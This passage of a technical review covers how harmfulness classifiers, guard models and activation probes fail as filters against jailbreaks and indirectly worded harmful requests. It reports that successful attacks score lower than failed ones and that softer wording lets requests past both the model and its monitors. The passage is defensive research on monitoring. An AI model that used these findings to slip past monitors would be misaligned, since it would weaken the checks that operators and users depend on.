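This reversal also appears among the plain harmful requests, with an AUROC of 0.128, so the wrappers don't create it, although only five of those requests succeeded. But differences between wrappers contribute to it. About 85% of the 1,971 pairs compare attacks with different wrappers, and a wrapper that works well and also lowers the score would by itself produce a reversal in those pairs. When Luo and colleagues compared only attacks that used the same wrapper, the AUROC was 0.333, closer to chance but still clearly below it.

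The severity of the requests may also contribute, because a model may answer mild requests more readily and a harmfulness score should rate them lower. But jailbreaks with higher scores were still more likely to fail in a regression that controlled for the wrapper and for the plain request's score and outcome, so severity probably explains only part of the effect.

Some of the reversal may also come from how the score measures attention. A longer prompt leaves less attention for the three artificial tokens, and wrapping reduced the share going to the whole system prompt from 38% to 23%. Luo and colleagues corrected for this and retrained the score, which moved the AUROC to 0.351. Four other scores trained on the same harmfulness labels also showed the reversal, with success AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248. Three of them insert no tokens, and one of those three uses the logits of refusal and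 agreement words instead of attention.

### What a filter would block

Luo and colleagues tested the reversal's practical effect by applying the 5% threshold from the first section, then a looser 10% threshold with an actual false positive rate of 11.1%. The table shows the results for the 100 wrapped harmful requests.

| | No filter | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks blocked (of 73) | 0 | 31 | 59 |
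| Successful attacks blocked (of 27) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Requests admitted | 100 | 65 | 33 |
| Harmful responses | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Harmful responses per admitted request | 27% | 35% | 58% |

The filter reduces the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23 or 19. Their rate among admitted requests rises only because the filter removes a larger share of the failed attacks than of the successful ones. Blocking 5.7% of all traffic at random would stop 1.5 of the 27 successful attacks on average. The filter stops four, about 2.6 times as many, while blocking the same share of harmless requests. The rise in the rate also depends on the test set containing only harmful requests. With the 100 wrapped harmless requests added, the rate after filtering at the 5% threshold is only 0.7 percentage points higher than with random blocking.

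At the stricter threshold, Luo and colleagues attribute 53% of the missed successful attacks to requests that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper, 23% to the general drop in scores from wrapping, and 24% (about five attacks) to the reversal. The reversal's share rises to 53% at the 10% threshold, where the filter catches most failed attacks but still misses most successful ones.

The order of scores among harmful requests matters only if the filter lets many of them through. Llama Guard 3 shows this when it reads only the instruction. Its AUROC for success was 0.507, which looks like a failure, but it gives a yes-or-no verdict, and this value is what results if it flagged 99 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, including all 27 that succeeded:

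(27/27 + 1/73) / 2 = 0.507.

The values for the other two target models also match this pattern. As a filter, Llama Guard 3 would therefore have stopped every successful attack. It would also have blocked about 31 of the 100 harmless wrapped requests, a figure implied by its AUROC of 0.840 for separating them from harmful ones. In the tests by Silverstein and colleagues, it flagged only 2% of ordinary harmless prompts.

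On 350 WildJailbreak prompts, which have no fixed wrappers, the attention score had an AUROC of 0.359 for predicting jailbreak success, and Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.625. Llama Guard 3 flagged successful attacks more often than failed ones. But it was also the main judge of the responses, which may make its flags look better at predicting success than they are.

### Why the order reverses

A likely explanation is that safety training teaches a model to refuse requests it represents as harmful. A score computed from the same representation is then highest for the requests the model is most likely to refuse. The harmful requests that succeed are then mostly those the model represents only weakly as harmful, so they get lower scores.

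For an instruction with score s, the probability of a harmful response is roughly

P(the request is harmful | s) × P(the model complies | the request is harmful, s).

As s rises, the first factor rises and the second falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the factors are 0.05 and 0.6 at a low score, 0.5 and 0.4 at a middle score, and 0.95 and 0.05 at a high score. Their products are 0.03, 0.20 and about 0.05. The instructions with middle scores are the most dangerous, but a filter that blocks the highest scores first will reach them only after the high-scoring ones.

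Luo and colleagues similarly suggest that wrapping weakens the features that indicate harm and separately changes the processes that control whether the model complies. They treat this as a hypothesis because their audit doesn't identify a cause.

Other studies only partly support it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that some jailbreaks do weaken a model's internal representation of harmfulness. But the types that weakened it most, which use distracting tasks or poems, were not the most successful. Similarly, in the audit, the drop from a request's plain score to its wrapped score was a poor predictor of which requests the wrapper turned into successes, with an AUROC of 0.421. The wrapped score itself was a much better predictor.

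Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks mainly weaken the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal mostly intact. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for attention heads. Successful attacks suppressed certain heads in early layers, while others in the middle layers kept responding to the harmful content.

This is consistent with the reversal. Yin and colleagues studied only successful attacks, and showed that these still differ from harmless prompts. Successful attacks can score above harmless prompts but below failed attacks, as they do in the audit. But the finding suggests that the result depends on which activations are used to compute the score. In 22 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks scored higher than failed ones by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for the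 number of heads tested.

### Other models and attacks

Luo and colleagues repeated the audit with two more target models. They also computed the score from each model's own attention, because a score taken from Llama might not suit the others. The table shows the score's AUROC for predicting success on the 100 wrapped harmful requests.

| Model used for the score | Llama 3.1 8B as target (27 successes) | Mistral 7B as target (70) | Qwen 2.5 7B as target (10) |
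|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.163 |
| Mistral | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.190 |
| Qwen | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.078 |

All six values are clearly below chance when Llama or Qwen is the target, but none of the three for Mistral is. Mistral answered 68 of the plain harmful requests and 70 of the wrapped ones, so the wrappers hardly changed how often it complied. Its results also fit the explanation based on refusal, because a harmfulness score has few refusals to predict when a model rarely refuses harmful requests.

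A higher harmfulness score predicted fewer harmful responses from Llama, and Qwen's score predicted this slightly better than Llama's own. The two models' scores must therefore reflect something in common about the requests. The outcomes, however, differed a great deal between models. Luo and colleagues drew five responses to each wrapped request from every model. For 81% of the requests, at least one model produced a harmful response while at least one other did not. This figure would be 29% if the choice of model made no difference. Mishra and colleagues found a similar spread. Of 509 prompts that led to a harmful response from at least one of seven models, only 18 did so for all seven.

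The audit also tests seven stronger attack methods on Llama. GCG searches for a suffix, and AutoDAN and AutoDAN-Turbo search for readable wrappers. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, Best-of-N tries many random variations, and Many-shot adds a long series of examples. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3 14B judge the responses.

| Attack | Requests | Success rate (Llama Guard 3 / Qwen3) | AUROC for success (Llama Guard 3 / Qwen3) |
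|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100 | 17% / 9% | 0.19 / 0.26 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 34% / 20% | 0.20 / 0.24 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 50 | 38% / 14% | 0.28 / 0.51 |
| TAP | 50 | 16% / 6% | 0.31 / 0.21 |
| Best-of-N | 200 | 94% / 26% | 0.35 / 0.54 |
| Many-shot | 200 | 18% / 18% | 0.48 / 0.49 |
| PAIR | 100 | 52% / 7% | 0.48 / 0.43 |

Only GCG and AutoDAN show a clear reversal under both judges. AutoDAN-Turbo shows one only with Llama Guard 3's labels. TAP shows one only with Qwen3's, and only three TAP attacks succeeded by those labels. Results for Best-of-N, Many-shot and PAIR are indistinguishable from chance under both judges. The abstract's claim that the reversal persists across seven attack families therefore overstates these results. But the score never reliably ranked successful attacks above failed ones, since no interval in either table lies entirely above 0.5.

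A score near chance can miss as many attacks as a reversed one. At the 5% threshold, the filter missed 325 of the 354 attacks that Llama Guard 3 labeled successful and 123 of the 133 that Qwen3 labeled successful.

The 23 AUROCs in the two tables (nine for the target models and fourteen for the attacks) are not independent, because they all come from one pool of 200 requests. Luo and colleagues estimate that the 23 together carry about as much information as 2.5 independent tests. The pooled AUROC is 0.313, with an interval of 0.212 to 0.422.

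### How reliable the outcome labels are

Models assigned every outcome label in the audit, and no human checked them. On the wrapped requests to Llama, Llama Guard 3 counted 27 successes, and Qwen3 counted only 14 of those. The two judges agreed on 87% of Llama's responses but only 66% of Mistral's. Luo and colleagues excluded a third judge from their conclusions because it labeled about 30% of outright refusals as compliance.

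*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. The HarmBench judge, a classifier trained for the task, found 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of the responses it marked as harmful really were. The other three judges were general models prompted for the task. They were mostly right when they marked a response as harmful, but each found only between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. Qwen3 was also prompted to act as a judge here, so it may have missed some successful jailbreaks, although it is larger than the models Gao tested and may have done better.

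*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and three other judges against 6,642 human labels, including labels for responses from Llama 3.1 8B. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The test was unusually hard because it included only responses that a separate judge had already marked as harmful, 78% of which people considered harmless. Accuracy on all responses would be higher, since plain refusals are easy to recognise.

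Random labelling errors couldn't have produced the reversal, because mixing successes with failures in both groups moves an AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it. Only errors related to the harmfulness score could have caused the reversal, for example if Llama Guard 3 rated harmless answers to mild requests as harmful.

If Llama Guard 3's 13 disputed successes were a random sample of the failures, removing them should have moved the AUROC further from 0.5, but it stayed at 0.220 with Qwen3's labels. So the disputed responses must also come from low-scoring requests. Either Qwen3 missed some real successes, or Llama Guard 3 tends to mislabel failures on low-scoring requests as successes, which would exaggerate the reversal. A person could probably settle this by reading the 13 responses. The reversal in the main test appears with both sets of labels, so it doesn't depend on the answer.

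The judge matters more for the stronger attacks, because several of them used Llama Guard 3 to guide their search. An attack that tries many variations can select responses that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues found this with Best-of-N, which had the highest success rate in one comparison but the lowest after they corrected for these errors. In the audit, Best-of-N's success rate was 94% with Llama Guard 3 as the judge and 26% with Qwen3.

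Random variation in the responses is a smaller concern. When Luo and colleagues sampled five responses from Llama to each wrapped request, the AUROC was between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how they defined success. They also found and corrected a bug that had attached some stored scores and responses to the wrong requests in five of the seven attack tests. The correction changed which individual results were significant but not the overall pattern.

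### Training on outcomes instead

The reversal could mean that a model's activations contain no usable information about success, or that training on harmfulness labels extracts the wrong information. The success probe from the previous section tests this, because Luo and colleagues trained it on the same attention measurements but with outcome labels. They kept both versions of each request in the same part of the data so that the probe couldn't learn from one and be tested on the other. The probe's AUROC on the wrapped harmful requests was 0.930, and it fell to about 0.50 when they shuffled the labels.

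The probe's AUROC was 0.156 higher than that of a baseline given each wrapper's success rate, which scored about 0.77. This suggests that the probe learned more than which wrappers work best. On a wrapper left out of training, the probe's AUROC was 0.875, with an interval of 0.800 to 0.939. Three of the five wrappers had only two successes each, so this figure depends mostly on the other two. With Qwen3's 14 successes as labels, the AUROC was 0.883, but the data were no longer enough to show that the probe had learned more than the wrappers' success rates.

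Much of what the probe learned may be the harmfulness signal in reverse. Reversing the order of a score turns an AUROC of 0.220 into 0.780. Luo and colleagues also report a harmfulness score that uses all 1,024 heads instead of 20. Its AUROC for success was 0.087, or 0.913 when reversed, which is almost as high as the AUROC of the probe trained on outcomes. A reversed harmfulness score would be useless as a filter, because it would block harmless instructions first.

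An outcome-trained probe could have the same problem if its training data include only harmful requests. If it blocked as many wrapped harmful requests as the original filter did at the 5% threshold, about 4 of the 65 it admitted (6.2%) would produce harm, instead of 23. But this comparison doesn't show how many harmless instructions the probe would block. An operator could combine the probe with a harmfulness classifier, or add harmless instructions to its training data and label them as producing no harm.

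The AUROC was 0.875 on an unseen wrapper, whereas the success probes of Kirch and colleagues often did worse than chance on an unseen attack method. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, but "unseen" means something different in each. The five wrappers in the audit are all short English texts that give a pretext for answering, so a probe trained on four of them has seen attacks much like the fifth. Kirch and colleagues used 35 methods, ranging from long series of examples to altered spelling, so an unseen one may have little in common with the rest. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction and don't claim that their probe would work on other kinds of attack.

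Kirch and colleagues also report accuracy, while the other study reports AUROC. If a new attack raises every score above the threshold, accuracy on balanced data falls to 50%, even if the scores still rank every positive example above every negative one. This could explain some of the failures, but not the accuracies well below 50%.

Success was harder to predict on the WildJailbreak prompts, which are more varied than the five wrappers. Even a probe trained on the outcomes of other prompts from the same collection reached an AUROC of only 0.725. A classifier that counts words reached 0.651 without access to the target model.

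## Harm that is implied instead of stated

The jailbreaks in the previous section add text around a request that still openly states what the user wants. Other instructions only imply the harm, and they can do so in three ways that pose different problems for a prompt-only classifier.

A user may have a harmful aim but word it indirectly, for example as a hypothetical or a question about somebody else. The instruction is still harmful, so H(x) is 1, and a classifier could in principle recognise it.

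A question may also be harmless while its likely answer is harmful. For example, a parent might ask how much fever medicine to give a child, and a wrong answer could hurt the child. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), which labels prompts and responses separately, calls a safe prompt with a harmful response "drift". H(x) is 0 here, so a correct harmfulness classifier lets the question through. Only an estimate of p_m(x), the probability that model m responds harmfully, would reveal the risk.

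Several requests may be harmless individually but harmful together. A classifier that reads only one of them can't detect the harm, because the same request could also belong to a harmless series.

### The same requests in three wordings

Karne's September 2026 study of indirect wording starts from 714 harmful requests in three public benchmarks. A language model rated how openly each request stated its aim, then wrote two more versions, so that each request had an indirect form that only implies the aim, a direct form that states it plainly, and a blunt form that spells out the harm. Karne dropped 67 requests, leaving 647 in the test set. Of those dropped, 29 were dropped because the model refused to rewrite them. Most of those 29 were about biology, so the study provides little evidence about that area.

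The comparison depends on the three versions asking for the same thing. Two judge models confirmed this for every rewritten version, and two people checked a sample of 100 sets. The two people found that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they picked out the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they ranked all three versions by explicitness in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, where guessing would give 17%. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore much more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

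The main target model was Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne sampled eight responses to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in the indirect wording, 71 in the direct wording and 12 in the blunt wording. The at-least-once rule counts some requests as answered even though Gemma usually refuses them, but it applies equally to all three wordings.

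Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. Karne graded the answers against the original requests, because the softer wording might have drawn milder answers. Two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people read 200 of the answers and judged nearly all of them usable responses to the original requests.

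### Recall on the requests that the model answers

A filter adds no protection when it blocks a request that the model would have refused anyway. Karne therefore calculated recall separately for the requests that Gemma answered and those it refused. The study tested seven monitors, made up of four guards and three probes that read Gemma's activations. The probes were a linear probe, an attention probe and a new implementation of Latent Guard. Karne set each monitor's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

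The table gives recall in percent, first on answered requests and then on refused ones. The last column shows how many of the 344 newly answered requests got past the monitor.

| Monitor | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Newly answered requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 / 26 | 35 / 83 | 50 / 95 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26 / 55 | 69 / 91 | 75 / 99 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 47 / 63 | 73 / 89 | 75 / 100 | 177 |
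| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 55 / 63 | 39 / 78 | 42 / 77 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 21 / 67 | 35 / 84 | 58 / 95 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 22 / 71 | 68 / 97 | 75 / 99 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 24 / 66 | 28 / 78 | 17 / 88 | 261 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, in every wording. With indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 was 6.4 times as likely to catch a refused request, while gpt-oss-safeguard was only 1.1 times as likely. (The recall figures for answered blunt requests are rough, because there were only 12.)

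Access to the target's activations did not help catch the indirect requests that Gemma answered, which are the ones that matter. The three activation-based monitors caught 66% to 71% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused, more than any guard did, but only 21% to 24% of those it answered. This weakness is not visible in AUROC. The attention probe's AUROC for separating indirect harmful requests from harmless prompts was 0.92, but at its threshold the probe missed 78% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

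Severity could explain part of the gap, because within a given wording Gemma may answer the milder requests, and the guards may rightly rate those as less harmful. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Pooled over the four guards, recall was still higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity may vary within a category too, but it can't explain why the same request gets a different verdict when its wording changes. WildGuard flagged 54% of all 647 requests in the indirect wording and 99% in the blunt one. For gpt-oss-safeguard, whose verdicts changed least with wording, the figures were 59% and 76%.

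A looser threshold helps some monitors considerably. At a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard missed 39 of the newly answered requests instead of 177, and its recall on answered requests was close to its recall on refused ones. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. An operator who could tolerate ten times as many false alarms would stop most of the newly answered requests with WildGuard. Karne writes that loosening the threshold doesn't close the gap, which is true of the ratio between the two recalls.

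The counts also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Karne used a different collection of chatbot conversations, Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344 requests instead of 245. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are even less certain, because its scores cluster so close to 1 that rounding errors determine some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next.

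The pattern was similar with Qwen3-32B as the target. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests, and 470 requests were newly answered. Each of the four guards missed between 195 and 422 of those 470. The exception to the pattern was gpt-oss-safeguard, whose recall on indirect requests was about the same whether Qwen3-32B answered or refused them, but it still missed 195 of the newly answered requests.

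### Combining monitors

Operators often run several monitors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. But blocking a request whenever either of two monitors flags it also produces more false positives. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the newly answered requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. However, the pair had a false positive rate of 1.8%, and at that same rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

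When Karne tightened both thresholds to bring the pair back to 1%, the pair missed 163 requests, slightly more than the single guard. Averaging the two monitors' rankings instead reduced the pair's misses to 133. None of the other 20 pairs beat the best single monitor by either method. A combination of all seven monitors, which flagged a request if any of them did, missed 184.

Karne concludes that the monitors miss the same requests. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than they would if their errors were independent, but the excess was small for the best pair. Even with independent errors, that pair would have missed 149 requests, almost as many as gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. The stricter thresholds needed to keep a pair's combined false alarms within the same limit therefore explain more of the disappointing result than the overlap does.

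### Explicit wording as a sign of harm

According to Karne, the gap exists because the target model and the monitors both use explicit wording as evidence of harm. When a user softens a request, both detect less harm in it, so the target answers and the monitor lets it through.

To test this in the target model, Karne measured Gemma's internal harmfulness signal at the last token of the instruction, in standard deviations (SD) of the signal among harmless prompts. Refused requests averaged between 3.1 and 4.9 SD, depending on the wording, and answered ones between 1.2 and 1.5. For the 344 newly answered requests, the signal was 3.8 SD lower in the softer version that Gemma answered than in the blunt version. Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1 SD is between the two groups' averages, so Latent Guard mostly catches requests that Gemma refuses. The same mechanism may help explain why successful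 jailbreaks had low harmfulness scores in the previous section.

Text guards don't use Gemma's activations, so claims about them need separate evidence. Inside Qwen3Guard, a similar signal fell by 2.1 SD for the same 344 requests. But a correlation doesn't show that wording causes the guard's verdict, so Karne also ran a steering test, which changes a model's activations directly without changing the text.

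For half of the requests, Karne subtracted Qwen3Guard's activations on the indirect version from those on the blunt version and averaged the differences. This gives a direction e, which represents the average effect of blunter wording. The next step was to take the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered, and replace the guard's activations h with

h + αe.

At α = 1, the push is as large as the average change from indirect to blunt wording. The table shows the percentage of requests the guard flagged.

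| Direction added | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt, from harmful requests | 26 | 57 | 91 | 100 |
| The same, with the guard's harm direction removed | 26 | 40 | 57 | 85 |
| Indirect to blunt, from harmless requests | 26 | 47 | 70 | 96 |
| Random direction | 26 | 28 | 28 | 26 |

The third row is the most informative. Its direction comes entirely from harmless prompts in different wordings, yet adding it made the guard flag nearly every request. This supports the idea that the guard's verdict depends on bluntness itself.

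Karne's test pushed only harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the same push would make the guard flag harmless text too. The guard flagged only 1.4% of held-out harmless prompts in their original wording, so bluntness alone isn't enough to trigger it in ordinary text. The test also covers only one guard, and removing a single harm direction may leave other information about harm in place. Karne calls the result consistent with the explanation but doesn't treat it as proof.

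A lower score for indirect wording is also partly justified. A novelist or a worried relative may phrase a question as indirectly as someone with a harmful aim, so the text is weaker evidence of harmful intent. The judges and annotators who confirmed that the versions shared an intent could compare them, but a guard sees only one. Still, most of Gemma's answers to these requests were harmful regardless of who might be asking, which gives an operator a reason to flag the requests.

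*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), a larger test of activation-based monitors, also found that rewording weakens them. It tested 38 ways of reading activations in 15 models, on requests with changed wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak wrappers. In every model, the original Latent Guard, applied at the end of the instruction, was worse at ranking requests by harmfulness than a simple classifier based on word counts. Trained probes at the same position did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples, so there was no sign that these activations held useful information beyond the text.

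Readings taken just before the model's response did better. They caught 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false positive rate. To see where such a gain comes from, suppose the model refuses a share π of the harmful requests, and the monitor catches a share r of the refused ones and a share a of the answered ones. The monitor's advantage over the refusals is

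(1 − π)a − π(1 − r).

All of the gain comes from requests counted as answered. But some of those requests were refused, because Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar identified refusals by stock phrases and missed refusals worded differently. The rest of the gain largely followed each model's tendency to refuse. An operator who runs a monitor alongside the model gets the model's refusals anyway, so only the first term, (1 − π)a, adds protection.

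### Training on harmful and harmless requests in every wording

If guards rely on explicit wording, training them on data in which wording doesn't predict the label should reduce that reliance. Karne tried this by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and testing it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in the indirect wording. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary prompts.

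The table gives percentages. The second column is recall on the 105 answered requests. The third is the false positive rate on harmless prompts reworded to be indirect, and the fourth is the false positive rate on XSTest's harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words. The last two are recall on 24 harmful test sets that the guard had not trained on, and recall on the part of those sets that uses persuasive framing.

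| Training data | Answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts | XSTest | 24 other test sets | Persuasive framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 | 8 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 | 12 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 | 58 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 | 36 |
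| The same, plus hard negatives from OR-Bench | 91 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 44 | 4 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, plus harmless requests with dangerous words and a distillation term | 88 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52 | 23 |

(For the harmless indirect prompts in the fifth row, an appendix to the paper gives 1.6 instead of 2.1.)

Karne cites a final recall of 98% in the introduction and 89% in the abstract, and the two figures come from different training sets. The guard with 98% recall was trained on harmful requests in all three wordings and on ordinary harmless prompts. All the indirect text in that training set was labelled "unsafe", and the guard wrongly flags 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings lowers recall to 89% and reduces those false alarms to about 1%.

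The false positive rate was still 9.4% on harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words. The three wordings didn't cause these errors, since the rate was higher after training on the harmful requests in their original form. In both cases, the harmless training data contained hardly any such words.

Adding hard negatives, the usual remedy, did more harm than good. Karne added 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench, which lowered the XSTest rate by about one point but reduced recall on persuasive framing from 36% to 4%. OR-Bench's prompts are mostly indirect questions near a harmful topic, all labeled "safe", and persuasive attacks have much the same style. When Karne added the prompts without any rewritten requests, recall on the 105 answered requests was 4%, compared with 24% for the original guard.

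The last recipe in the table raises half as many false alarms on XSTest as the 89% recipe, but its recall on persuasive framing is 13 points lower.

Five of the recipes, counting the original guard, were also tested on Llama Guard 3, where the effects were larger. Training on harmful requests in three wordings raised recall on the answered requests from 5% to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of the harmless indirect prompts. Adding the harmless versions lowered recall to 91% and the share of harmless indirect prompts flagged to 1.3%, but the false positive rate on XSTest was 30%, and the distillation recipe only reduced it to 13%. The test with hard negatives covered only Qwen3Guard.

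The 89% figure probably overestimates recall on real traffic. The same model wrote the training and test versions from the same instructions, so the guard may partly have learned that model's style. Recall on the other test sets rose much less, from 44% to 55%. The original guard reaches 53% on those sets with its threshold loosened to a false positive rate of 2%, and it then flags only 1.6% of the XSTest questions. Retraining therefore improved recall on those sets only slightly more than loosening the threshold did, though loosening it doubles false alarms on ordinary prompts. The benefit of retraining was much clearer on the 105 answered requests, since the original guard caught only 45% of them at the looser threshold.

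### Classifiers that state the user's intent

Another approach is to make a classifier state the user's aim before it classifies the prompt. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built a small dataset for this called AIMS. They took 1,275 prompts that a group of classifiers had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students each labelled a share of the prompts and wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted.

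People also find these prompts hard to label. When several students labelled the same prompt, their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55). The new labels differed from the original dataset's for about 27% of the prompts. So a classifier that infers intent from one instruction is often predicting a label that careful readers disagree on.

In the simplest version, the classifier learns to write the intent followed by the label. On two validation sets, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 0.750 when trained this way and 0.668 when trained to write only the label. Asking for the intent also helped without fine-tuning, raising the average from 0.631 to 0.670, but training on the students' descriptions roughly doubled the gain.

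The best version used reinforcement learning. The classifier wrote its reasoning, an intent and a label. Its reward was the product of several scores, so a wrong label reduced the reward to zero. One score came from a judge model that compared the intent with the student's description. The classifier's average F1 over five benchmarks was 0.836, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4, the best general model tested, and 0.809 for the best guard. When the classifier still had to write an intent but the reward ignored its quality, F1 was 0.818.

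The gain of 0.018 from rewarding accurate intents came mostly from two benchmarks. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations. F1 fell slightly, from 0.871 to 0.863, on WildGuardTest, which includes many disguised requests. The reward therefore seems to have helped more with recognizing harmless requests that contain alarming words than with detecting hidden aims.

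A third method trained the classifier to prefer the students' intents over wrong ones it had generated. The better of its two main variants scored 0.812, up from 0.792 before this training. But the 0.812 came from the run with the best validation score out of ten, and the ten runs averaged 0.795.

Some of the improvement also comes from better labels. In a controlled comparison, Ferrao and colleagues trained one classifier on the original labels, one on the students' labels, and one on the students' labels and intents. Their F1 scores were 0.800, 0.811 and 0.822 respectively, so the intents contributed about half of the gain.

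*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) used intent labels on a much larger scale, with about 812,000 training examples that a language model had annotated. Its 4-billion-parameter guard writes an intent, then a category of harm, then a verdict. It averaged an F1 of 0.886 on ten prompt benchmarks, compared with 0.852 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The two guards also differ in training data and method, so the gap can't be credited to the intent labels. There are only three intent labels, for normal use, risky content and attacks. Attacks make up 1.35% of the examples, so for nearly all of the data the intent label closely follows the safety label.

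Both teams report F1 on benchmarks with harmfulness labels, but neither measured recall on the requests that a target model would answer. All seven of Karne's monitors were weakest on those requests.

### Harmless-looking questions with harmful answers

*Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of questions that look innocent but lead to harmful answers. It introduced AttaQ, a set of questions meant to draw such answers. Some came from people who had tried to make a model misbehave. A language model wrote the others from a list of harmful topics or from 94 offences in Wikipedia's article on crime. Many of the questions ask openly about crimes, so AttaQ only partly tests innocent-looking questions.

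Kour and colleagues scored the answers with a model trained on people's preferences, which reads each answer together with its question. The same answer can be harmful or harmless depending on the question. A street address is harmless if the user asked for a nearby restaurant, but it may not be if the user asked where a particular executive lives.

Kour and colleagues also scored the answers for hateful, abusive or profane language. These scores were almost unrelated to the harmfulness scores, with a correlation of −0.1, so a harmful answer can be polite. The researchers warn that language scores also miss questions that seem naive but might draw a harmful answer, though they measured the correlation only on answers.

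Harm scores were only weakly correlated between models, with a maximum of 0.26 for any pair. A classifier for this kind of harm would therefore need outcome labels from the model it protects.

Kour and colleagues also looked for topics on which a particular model tends to fail. Their best method starts with each question in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters closest in meaning, unless the merger would mix harmful and harmless answers too much. An operator could crudely estimate p_m(x) before the model answers by treating a new question as risky if it is near a harmful cluster, but they used the clusters to describe weaknesses and did not test them as predictors. The five most harmful clusters held between 3.6% and 6.0% of the questions, depending on the model, so a rule based on them alone would cover few cases.

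Later studies tested monitors on DiaSafety, a collection of dialogues in which the harm depends on context. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), classifiers trained to detect toxic language did poorly on it, and Llama Guard 3 did only moderately better. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's activations and was trained on openly harmful examples. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 on a set of harmful advice but only 0.71 to 0.72 on DiaSafety.

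## Attacks, sources and kinds of harm absent from training

A classifier usually does best on instructions that resemble its training data, and the instructions it receives in use can differ from that data in four ways. An attacker may use a method with no examples in the training set. The instructions may come from another source, with different formatting, length and topics. They may be in another language, or in an encoding such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. They may ask for a kind of harm that the training set doesn't cover. Researchers can test how a classifier handles any of these differences by leaving examples of it out of training and then testing the classifier on them.

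| What is new | What researchers leave out of training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack method | Every prompt that uses one method | Close relatives of the method may remain in training |
| Data source | One whole dataset | Datasets differ in attacks, topics and style all at once |
| Language or encoding | Every prompt in that form | Harmful and harmless test prompts must both change form |
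| Kind of harm | Every prompt in one harm category | Categories overlap, so related prompts may remain |

### How random splits flatter a classifier

In an ordinary random split, every dataset contributes prompts to both the training set and the test set, so the test contains no new attacks, sources or kinds of harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this raises scores. The study combined 18 datasets, totalling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text such as business emails. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four target models at the end of the user's message.

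Fomin first split the prompts at random into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained a probe on the rest, and tested it on the omitted dataset. The table gives the AUROC for separating malicious from harmless prompts.

| Target model | Random split | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
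| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin concludes that random splits overstate AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points (the listed values for the smallest model differ by 16.9).

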